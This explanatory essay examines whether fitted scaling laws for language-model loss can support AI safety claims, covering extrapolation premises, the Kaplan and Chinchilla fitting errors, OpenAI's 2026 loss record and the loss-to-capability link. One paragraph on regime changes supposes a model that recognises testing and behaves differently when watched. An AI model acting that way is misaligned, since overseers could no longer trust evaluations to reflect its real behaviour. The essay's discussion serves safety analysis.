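# Fitted Empirical Laws and First-Principles Theory as Grounds for AI Safety Claims

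## What does it mean to rest a safety claim on a fitted law?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, predict a good deal about a model before they train it. They train a series of small models, measure each one, fit a curve to the measurements and extend the curve to the size they plan to build. Developers first did this to plan expensive training runs, but it now bears on safety too. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that governments writing AI laws largely assumed that scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, is the path to more capable systems. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed common limits, based partly on a pretraining measurement, that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

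A safety claim is a statement, made with a stated level of confidence, that a given system will not cause a given harm under given conditions. A developer may present such claims in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When part of the evidence is a curve extended past the data it was fitted to, the claim depends on every assumption behind the extension.

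### Training a model and measuring it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers that run into the billions or more. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the parameters start at random values. The training program repeatedly takes a passage from an enormous body of text, compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that followed, and adjusts the parameters to make those tokens more probable.

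The score that guides the adjustments is the loss. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains it through surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and a token to which it gave one eighth costs 3. The loss is the average over all *T* tokens in the text:

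$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The pretraining loss that developers use to judge a model is this average, computed on text held out from training so that the model cannot score well by memorising. A lower loss is better. Some developers report perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. A loss of 3 bits is a perplexity of 8, which is the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

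Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pretraining. The model produces outputs, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes RL in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and harmless assistant. Pretraining loss is the measurement that developers predict best, but it does not depend on RL, which shapes much of the behaviour users see.

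A full-sized training run costs too much to repeat for every design choice, so developers compare designs on small models and small datasets. The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) point out in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that this makes sense only because engineers expect performance to change in a regular way as parameters and data increase. A scaling law is an equation that expresses this regularity by relating a model's performance to its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. When performance is measured by loss, the equation is usually a power law. Engineers use it to work out in advance how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more text.

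### Fitted laws and first-principles theories

A fitted law, which physicists also call a phenomenological law, is an equation that researchers choose because it matches measurements, without deriving why it holds. Scaling laws are an example. In a first-principles theory, researchers derive a system's behaviour from the rules governing its parts and state their approximations.

Planetary motion is the classic example of a fitted law paired with a first-principles theory. Johannes Kepler worked from Tycho Brahe's accurate astronomical observations and published his laws between 1609 and 1621. According to one of them, the square of a planet's period (the length of its year) is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun. Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and the square root of 5.2 cubed is 11.9, which is Jupiter's period in years. Kepler had ideas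 about a physical cause, but the support for the rule came from its fit to the data.

Isaac Newton derived the rule from a law of force. For a circular orbit the derivation takes two lines. Gravity pulls a planet towards the Sun with an acceleration of *GM/r*², where *M* is the Sun's mass, *r* the distance and *G* a constant. Motion in a circle at speed *v* requires an acceleration of *v*²/*r*. Setting the two equal, and writing the speed as 2π*r*/*T* for a period *T*, gives

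$$T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2}{GM}\,r^3$$

This is Kepler's rule with its constant explained. With Jupiter's mass in place of the Sun's, the same equation applies to Jupiter's moons, but a constant measured on the planets does not. We can also estimate the error from the equation's approximations, which we could not do with a fitted curve alone. For example, the equation ignores the planet's own mass, and including it replaces *M* with the sum of the two masses. Since Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, the correction to its period is about 0.05 per cent.

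Newton's theory explained Kepler's rule, and the rule also supported the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaac Newton*, Newton noticed the connection between the rule and an inverse-square force in the mid-1660s, and he used the rule as evidence for the force in his *Principia*. Newtonian theory is itself an approximation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* explains that physicists since Einstein have regarded it as highly accurate only in limited circumstances.

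Most working models fall between Kepler's laws, which were fitted to data, and Newton's, which explain them from more basic principles. For example, whether water in a pipe flows smoothly or turbulently depends on the Reynolds number, which engineers compute from the pipe's diameter and the water's speed, density and viscosity. The formula comes from the equations of fluid motion, but the value at which turbulence sets in comes from experiment. Scaling laws for AI are mostly fitted, like Kepler's. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a first-principles "learning mechanics" is emerging, but acknowledges that no framework can reliably predict the exponents of the observed scaling laws in realistic settings.

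### Four premises

Suppose a developer trains eight small models and measures how often each one complies with requests to write malicious software. A curve through the eight results predicts that the planned model, a hundred times larger, will comply 2 per cent of the time. The developer has decided that anything above 5 per cent would be unacceptable, and concludes that the model will be safe to release. The gap between 2 and 5 is the safety margin, the distance deliberately left between the expected demand on a system and the point at which it fails. The conclusion needs four premises:

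1. The law fits the data.
2. The form of the law persists at the new scale.
3. The measured quantity tracks the harm.
4. The error of the prediction is small compared with the safety margin.

We can settle only the fit from the eight results, and it is the least informative of the four, because curves with quite different shapes can pass close to the same few points and diverge further out. Using a fitted law outside the range of its data is called extrapolation.

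Developers often learn only afterwards whether a fitted form persists. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. Writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, they found that loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Extending the earlier line would have underestimated the later rate by a factor of about seven. That line related loss to release dates, however, whereas a scaling law relates loss to inputs such as computing power. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a mundane explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power almost at once. If so, the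 relation between inputs and loss could have held throughout. The time trend cannot show whether it did, because it contains no information about what drove the loss down.

The premise that the measured quantity tracks the harm can fail even when the prediction is perfect. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from RL. Loss can also stop tracking capability altogether. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss on ordinary text is infinite. An auditor would easily catch that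 trick, but Larsen and his co-authors expect subtler ones.

A small error in predicted loss can matter. At the pace Cotra and colleagues found for 2022 to 2025, an error of 0.02 equals most of a year's progress in pretraining. At the later pace, it equals about seven weeks. Whether either is tolerable depends on how much more dangerous each model is than the last, and a loss value doesn't show where danger begins. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as remarking that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

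The argument works only if all four premises are true. A developer who is 90 per cent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 66 per cent sure that all of them hold. If one is false, the system may still be safe, but the curve is no longer a reason to believe that it is.

### Changes of regime

The onset of turbulence in a pipe is a regime change, meaning a change in conditions after which a different process governs the outcome and the old law may no longer hold. Measurements taken in smooth flow remain correct, but they don't predict how the fluid moves once it is turbulent. For AI, five kinds of change matter most.

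A process too weak to notice in a small model may dominate in a large one. Some researchers have reported abilities that appear abruptly as models grow, though Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite evidence that the choice of scoring method produces some of these jumps.

*A new training stage.* Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to RL and to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The cause is hard to isolate because, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes, heavier RL, longer reasoning and greater computing power at the time of use all arrived within a few months. Even so, the gains outside pretraining are large. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds that, among reasoning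 models with the same loss whose parameters anyone can download, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best such models overall, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' private models. A limit on loss could itself cause this kind of regime change. Lorica reports from Anthropic's response to the OpenAI proposal that companies held back in pretraining would have an incentive to get more out of RL.

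Simon and colleagues specify that the power laws for loss hold within a family of similar designs. A developer who changes the design, the training text or how text is split into tokens may need to fit a new curve, and the old and new losses may not be comparable.

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running programs or sending messages, to complete a task. If each of a thousand agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious failure on a given day, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one that day is 63 per cent. If the agents exchange messages, one failure can make others more likely, and tests on single agents don't measure how much more likely.

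If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, a curve fitted to its test results may predict the next test result very well but provide little evidence about its behaviour in use. Adding more tests of the same sort would make the curve more precise without fixing this problem.

### Averages and rare events

Pretraining loss is unusually easy to predict because it is an average over many tokens, so the random errors of individual tokens largely cancel. For independent samples, the uncertainty of an average shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. Simon and colleagues also find that, across the study of neural networks, the quantities that follow simple laws are mostly aggregates over many weights and samples.

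Safety claims often concern events that barely affect an average. Suppose one token in a million belongs to a disastrous output, and each such token adds 20 bits of surprisal. The average loss rises by 0.00002 bits, far too little to notice on a loss curve. Testing for such events directly takes many trials. If the true rate of failure is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. To be 95 per cent confident that failures are rarer than one in a million, a tester therefore needs about three million trials with no failures, under the same conditions as real use. At that rate, a service that handles a hundred million conversations a day would still have about a hundred failures daily.

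A tester can run fewer tests by measuring milder, more common failures and extending a curve towards the rare ones. This is also extrapolation, along severity or rarity, and it needs the same four premises. Theory doesn't currently offer an easy alternative, because the emerging theory that Simon and colleagues describe is meant more to predict the average case accurately than to bound the worst case rigorously.

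Developers already commit large sums based on scaling laws that nobody can fully explain, which is some reason to think a fitted curve can deserve trust without a derivation. But a safety claim usually has to cover conditions that nobody has measured yet, and a curve's past accuracy is evidence about those conditions only if the same process still produces the results. Can more measurements, wider margins and fresh checks on each new model provide enough assurance that it does, or must someone first understand why the curve holds?

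## How well do scaling laws predict the loss of larger models?

Scaling laws predict a larger model's loss well when developers train it the same way as the small ones, tune the small ones thoroughly and don't extend the curve too far. Even so, two of the best-known published laws disagreed about how to spend a computing budget, and one of them contained a fitting error that stood for two years. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised the most widely used form in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

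$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here *L* is the pretraining loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate from small training runs.

*E* is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because text is partly unpredictable. After the words "my sister's name is", even a perfect predictor would have to spread its probability over many names. The second term, *A*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup>, is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third, *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>, is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Together, these two terms are the reducible loss.

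In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the formula's constants as *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, *a* = 0.348 and *b* = 0.366. They used natural logarithms, so the loss is in nats, each about 1.44 bits. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 2.53, made up of an irreducible 1.82, 0.36 from limited model size and 0.36 from limited data. Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by only about 0.08. An infinitely large model trained on the same 20 billion tokens would still have a loss of about 2.17, because adding parameters doesn't reduce the data term.

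### How loss falls with computing power

A developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total compute for training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens is therefore *C* ≈ 6*ND* operations.

With *C* fixed, a developer who makes the model 1 per cent bigger must use about 1 per cent less text. The size term then shrinks by about *a* per cent and the data term grows by about *b* per cent. At the best split these two changes cancel:

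$$a\,\frac{A}{N^{a}}=b\,\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Combining this condition with *C* = 6*ND* gives the best size and the best amount of text for each budget:

$$N\propto C^{\,b/(a+b)},\qquad D\propto C^{\,a/(a+b)}$$

Putting these back into the loss formula makes both reducible terms fall at the same rate:

$$L-E\;\propto\;C^{-ab/(a+b)}$$

If *a* and *b* are equal, model size and data should each grow as the square root of compute. With the constants above, the exponent in the last equation is 0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, and about 49 times the compute halves it.

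### Fitting the curve

Researchers first fix everything the formula leaves out: the network's design, the source of the training text, the method of splitting text into tokens, and the held-out text for measuring loss. They then choose a range of model sizes and amounts of data. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

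Each run also needs suitable hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. If it's too low, the model learns slowly, and if it's too high, training becomes unstable. Engineers usually lower the rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the final loss. The scaling law is supposed to describe the best loss achievable at each size, so a badly tuned run gives a misleading data point.

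The fitting program then searches for the five constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of predicted and measured loss and used an error measure that limits the influence of outlying runs. This search can settle on a poor solution near its starting point, so they repeated it from many starting points and kept the best result.

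They also estimated the best split in two other ways, without using the formula. In one, they trained models of different sizes at each of several fixed compute budgets and found the size with the lowest loss for each budget. A model that is too small for its budget lacks capacity, and one that is too big sees too little text, so loss falls and then rises as size increases. Comparing the best sizes across budgets shows how the best size grows with compute.

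A good final step is to fit the curve without the largest models and check whether it predicts their loss. This tests the extrapolation directly, but only up to the largest model the researchers can afford to train.

### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI gave the best-known demonstration in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after the training run for GPT-4 began, its researchers predicted the final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code that they had kept out of the training text. They fitted a simpler curve with compute as the only input:

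$$L(C)=E+kC^{-m}$$

Researchers fitted a scaling law to models trained with the same methods as GPT-4 but with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. They did not use partial results from the GPT-4 run itself. GPT-4's final loss fell very close to the fitted curve.

The forecast is strong evidence that a fitted law can hold across a factor of 10,000 in compute. OpenAI had worked towards this result by developing training methods that behaved predictably at different scales, and it used the small runs to prepare for the large one. But OpenAI published a plot without the fitted constants or GPT-4's size and compute, so outsiders can't calculate the error or check how much the result depended on the choice of curve. It is also only one forecast, and companies have more reason to publish forecasts that succeed than ones that fail.

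Developers still use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool for this purpose but objects to using it as the basis for a safety limit.

### Two laws that disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, also published the first widely used scaling laws for language models, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They studied models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that the best model size grows as *C*<sup>0.73</sup> and the amount of text as *C*<sup>0.27</sup>. Hoffmann and colleagues later found exponents close to 0.5 for both.

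The difference between the two laws grows with the compute budget. With a thousand times more compute, the optimal model under the 2020 law is about 155 times larger and is trained on about 6.5 times more text. Under the 2022 law, the optimal model and its training text are both about 32 times larger.

Developers had already spent heavily on models that were too big for their training data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) say in *Small-Scale Experiments* that early language models were under-trained because of the 2020 law. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. That is fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 or so that the later work suggests.

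Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla performed better on nearly every test they ran. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, the formula gives a reducible loss of about 0.182 for Gopher and 0.157 for Chinchilla. The formula also predicts that a model with a good balance of parameters and tokens could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

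Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song found in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) that the 2020 law got this wrong in large part because Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding table out of their parameter counts. This table stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. It holds about 39 million of the 124 million parameters in the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, but only about 0.6 billion of the 175 billion in GPT-3. From this GPT-2 model to GPT-3, the total count grows about 1,400 times, while the count without the table grows about 2,000 times. Leaving the table out therefore makes the best model size appear to grow faster than it does, especially if most of the models in the fit are small. Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's study with Kaplan's way of counting and range of model sizes, and got exponents close to Kaplan's.

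Tomer Porian and colleagues took an experimental approach in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced the 2020 result on two datasets and then corrected its methods one at a time until they got the 2022 result. They identified three causes:

- Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute used by the network's last layer, which is a large share of the total in a small model.
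- They used a warm-up period, in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero, that was too long for small models. It took up much of a short training run.
- They did not retune the optimiser, the program that adjusts the parameters, for each model size.

Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the main cause was how the 2020 study lowered the learning rate during training, but Porian and colleagues found that this was not essential.

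These errors were all largest for the smallest models, so they changed the slope of the line. A constant error, such as measuring every loss 2 per cent too high, would have affected the recommended split much less. The researchers could not have found the problem by checking how closely their line fit their own points, so other teams had to repeat the work with different methods to find it.

The 2020 laws also described loss as a pure power law with no irreducible term, so the predicted loss falls towards zero as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues recognised that this could not continue, and calculated that their own equations would contradict one another at around a trillion parameters. Their exponent for compute was 0.05, so 10,000 times the compute would reduce the loss to about 63 per cent of its starting value. A loss of 2.55 would fall to 1.61, below the 1.82 that Besiroglu and colleagues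 estimated as the minimum for Hoffmann's data. The comparison is rough because the studies used different text and measured compute differently, but it illustrates how much a prediction can depend on the form of the equation.

### An error in the corrected law

The 2022 law also had a problem, because its fitted formula disagreed with Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods of estimating the optimal model size. The published constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. For Gopher's compute budget, the formula gave an optimal size of about 40 billion parameters, while the other two methods gave between 60 and 70 billion.

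Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they recovered about 240 points from a figure in the paper and refitted the formula. The published constants fitted these points poorly. The published confidence intervals were also far too narrow. Intervals that tight would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably carried out fewer than 500. One of the original authors traced the poor fit to the fitting program, which averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The result was so small that the search stopped early. With the refitted constants, the recommended size for Gopher's budget is about 72 billion parameters, which agrees with the other two methods.

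The refit changed the exponents by less than 0.1, but extrapolation makes the difference larger. Suppose a developer fits the law at a budget of 10<sup>20</sup> operations, within the range of Hoffmann's experiments, and extrapolates to a budget 10,000 times larger, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. The published exponent for compute is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62 = 0.154, and the refitted one is 0.178. At the larger budget, about 24 per cent of the reducible loss remains under the published law (10,000<sup>−0.154</sup>) and about 19 per cent under the refitted one (10,000<sup>−0.178</sup>).

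| | Hoffmann and colleagues, published | Besiroglu and colleagues, refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for compute | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Reducible loss left after 10,000 times the compute | 24% | 19% |
| Predicted loss at 10<sup>20</sup> operations | 2.60 | 2.55 |
| Predicted loss at 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 1.91 | 1.96 |

The published law predicts that a larger share of the reducible loss remains, but its total is still lower because its irreducible loss is lower. At 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the two predictions differ by 0.05, or about 2.5 per cent. That would be a good result for many engineering forecasts, but it is about a third of the reducible loss that the refitted law predicts will remain at that scale, which is about 0.14. With unlimited compute, the gap would grow to 0.13.

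### What small models can reveal

Many researchers have concluded that developers should leave the smallest models out when fitting scaling laws because of the errors they introduce, and some consider laws based on models below about 100 million parameters unreliable. Lourie and colleagues argue that small models do follow scaling laws, but that researchers rarely tune them well enough to see it.

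They fitted their laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, checked their methods on models with 67 million to 134 million, and reserved models with 268 million for the final test. The test models were about eight times larger than the largest fitted models and used about 64 times the compute. At each size, they tried random combinations of hyperparameters and kept the best.

Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law with 4 combinations per model size. With 16, the points were still too noisy to fit reliably. With 64, a law appeared but its predictions were imprecise, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. A researcher who stopped at 16 could easily have concluded that models this small do not follow a scaling law.

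Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. This helps to explain why poor tuning makes loss appear to fall too steeply with model size. A researcher who tries the same few combinations at every size will usually get close to the best loss for the large models but miss it for the small ones, which makes the small models look worse than they should.

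Small models can be tuned thoroughly because training compute grows with the square of model size when data grows in proportion. Training one model with a billion parameters takes about as much compute as training 1,024 models with 34 million parameters, or 65,536 models with 4 million.

Some of these findings seem to conflict with the earlier explanations of the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters and found that each gave a reasonable law, whereas Pearce and Song thought the choice mattered a great deal. Lourie and colleagues also found that lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error on the test models by 98 per cent, whereas Porian and colleagues found the same step inessential. The results are probably compatible, because a method can be good enough for one purpose and poor for another.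 The two earlier papers were about how to divide compute between model size and data, while Lourie and colleagues measured how well the curve predicted loss.

Even with thorough tuning, the predictions got worse further from the data. Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with independent samples, each with 128 runs at each of four model sizes from 4 million to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed closely near the data and then spread apart, mainly because the estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. Small models' losses are far above that minimum, so they contain little information about its value, but predictions for larger models depend on it more.

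The effect of an error in the slope grows in a similar way. Suppose a developer measures the reducible loss at two compute budgets, one ten times the other, and the measurement is 1 per cent too high at the smaller budget and 1 per cent too low at the larger. A line fitted through the two points on logarithmic axes then falls by about an extra 2 per cent for every tenfold increase in compute. At 10,000 times the larger budget, the predicted reducible loss is about 9 per cent too low.

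This uncertainty can change an engineering decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two designs that differ in where they place normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a stable range. Pre-norm puts these layers before each main processing step, and post-norm puts them after it. Pre-norm did better at the sizes they tested. When they let each design have its own irreducible loss, the fitted curves predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at larger sizes, but when they assumed the same irreducible loss for both, pre-norm stayed ahead. They could not tell from the data which assumption was right, so they preferred pre-norm, partly because it was easier to tune and did better where the curves were most reliable.

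More runs reduce the error from imperfect tuning, at a rate that depends on how many hyperparameters effectively matter. Lourie and colleagues estimate that this error shrinks as *M*<sup>−2/γ</sup>, where *M* is the number of random combinations tried and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. Cutting the error to a quarter takes twice as many runs if γ is 1, and 16 times as many if γ is 4. They found that γ falls towards 1 as models grow, which is another reason to put most of the tuning effort into small models.

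### The break in OpenAI's record

All of these studies compare models trained under controlled conditions, whereas the loss record that OpenAI published in November 2026 plots loss against time for models released over four years. OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is the loss in nats (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). All the figures come from a held-out sample of OpenAI's code, so they aren't comparable with Hoffmann's.

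*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model reached about 0.76, but loss changed very little for almost three years in between. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) gives 0.902 to 0.904 for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and about 0.876 for the larger GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4 and that the steady improvement started with GPT-5.3.

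Cotra, Denain and their co-author got their sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to this record, one before February 2026 and one after, excluding OpenAI's unreleased internal model. METR now gives a range of about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). That wide a range isn't surprising, since the earlier line averages a sharp drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and a long plateau.

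A standard scaling law suggests that progress should have slowed instead. Suppose a developer quadruples its compute every year and the exponent for compute is 0.178. The reducible loss then falls by about 22 per cent each year. If it starts at 0.40, it falls by 0.088 in the first year, 0.068 in the second and 0.053 in the third. For the yearly drop to grow sevenfold, compute or the efficiency of its use has to grow much faster than before.

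How much faster depends on the irreducible loss, which nobody outside OpenAI can calculate from the published figures. As an illustration, suppose the exponent of 0.178 also applies to OpenAI's code. The fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 would then require about 2.6 times the compute if the irreducible loss is zero, about 11 times if it is 0.5, and about 100 times if it is 0.65.

One explanation is that OpenAI found better training methods or better data, which would let it reach a lower loss with the same compute, so the old curve would no longer apply. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured such gains by combining training methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At a budget of 10<sup>19</sup> operations, newer data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and newer model designs a 3.7-fold increase. They found that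 the two gains were mostly independent. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year.

Patel and Han measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss, because losses are hard to compare when the training data changes. They warn that better data may matter less for large models, but their results still suggest that efficiency is a large part of pretraining progress. Anthropic's figures suggest the same, since Faisal reports that the company trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, far less than outsiders had assumed. But steady gains in efficiency would produce a steady trend, so to explain the break, the gains must have sped up in 2026 or reached OpenAI's models all at once.

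Delayed scaling, gw's backlog explanation, would explain why they arrived together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, nicknamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2. That is long enough for one of the largest training runs, which outsiders think take three or four months. gw doesn't claim that delayed scaling is definitely the explanation, but considers it the leading one.

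This explanation fits both the plateau and the drop. It also implies that the later slope is a poor basis for a long-term forecast, because OpenAI can use up a backlog only once.

The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord has raised this concern, and that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Larger vocabularies usually split the same text into fewer tokens, so each token carries more surprisal. For example, if a passage has a total surprisal of 91 nats, the loss is 0.91 nats per token when the passage is split into 100 tokens and 1.01 when it is split into 90, although the model predicts the passage equally well. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the record would understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and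 make the later acceleration look larger.

Ord also pointed out that recent models train on more code, which could lower their loss on code without a similar improvement elsewhere. Ivanov found that this matters little among the 19 downloadable reasoning models he studied. He measured their loss on code, web text and a mixture of other data, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and found strong correlations among all three. But his sample does not include OpenAI's private models.

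Anthropic's record gives some support for a real acceleration. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. Anthropic used its own data, so an error in OpenAI's sample can't explain Anthropic's apparent acceleration. The difference between the companies before 2026 also fits gw's account, since OpenAI appears to have had more catching up to do.

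My reading of the evidence would be easy to check with better data. The most useful would be what Raschka has asked for, the same chart with training compute in place of dates. The 2026 models should lie close to a curve fitted to the earlier models if delayed scaling explains the break, and below it if OpenAI's methods or data improved. Remeasuring all the models on a larger and more varied sample, with a correction for tokenizers, would show how much of the drop is an artefact.

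## Does a predicted loss tell us what a model will be able to do?

Predicted loss is a fair guide to a model's average score over many tasks, but it predicts single abilities poorly and does not capture most of what reinforcement learning adds. A developer who wants to know whether a planned model could break into a computer network first needs to predict the model's loss from its compute, using the scaling laws already described. The developer then needs to use that loss to predict the model's score on a downstream task, meaning a test of an ability such as answering questions or repairing code.

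A common choice for the second step is a logistic curve, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle:

$$y=b+\frac{a}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}$$

Here *y* is the score, *L* is the loss, *b* is the score from guessing and *a* is the distance from *b* to the ceiling. *L*<sub>0</sub> is the loss at which the score is halfway between guessing and the ceiling, and *k* sets the steepness of the curve. Suppose that on a four-choice test *b* is 25 per cent, *a* is 70 points, *L*<sub>0</sub> is 2.0 and *k* is 10. A model with a loss of 2.3 scores 28 per cent, barely better than guessing. At a loss of 2.0 the score is 60 per cent, and at 1.9 it is 76 per cent.

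An error in the predicted loss hardly changes the predicted score at the flat end of this curve, but in the middle, predicting a loss of 2.05 instead of 2.00 lowers the score by almost 9 points. The losses predicted by the published and refitted versions of Hoffmann's law also differed by 0.05 at 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further assumptions behind the curve. The first is that the average loss contains everything needed to predict every task, and the second is that scores follow a logistic shape.

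OpenAI had an early success with this kind of forecast. Its GPT-4 report describes using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of short Python programming problems. The researchers grouped the problems by difficulty and fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the rate itself. The forecast was accurate for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. OpenAI also noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse as models grow.

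### From a probability to a right answer

Loss is an average over many tokens, whereas the answer to a multiple-choice question is right or wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the steps between the two. The model first gives the correct answer some probability, out of everything it could have written. The testing program then ignores everything except the listed choices and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. It takes the most probable choice as the model's answer and scores it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

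Suppose a small model gives the correct choice a probability of 0.02 and the three wrong ones 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. The correct choice is the most probable of the four, so the model gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct choice 0.04, but gives one of the wrong choices 0.05 and the other two 0.005 each. Its surprisal on the correct choice is one bit lower than the small model's, but it gets the question wrong.

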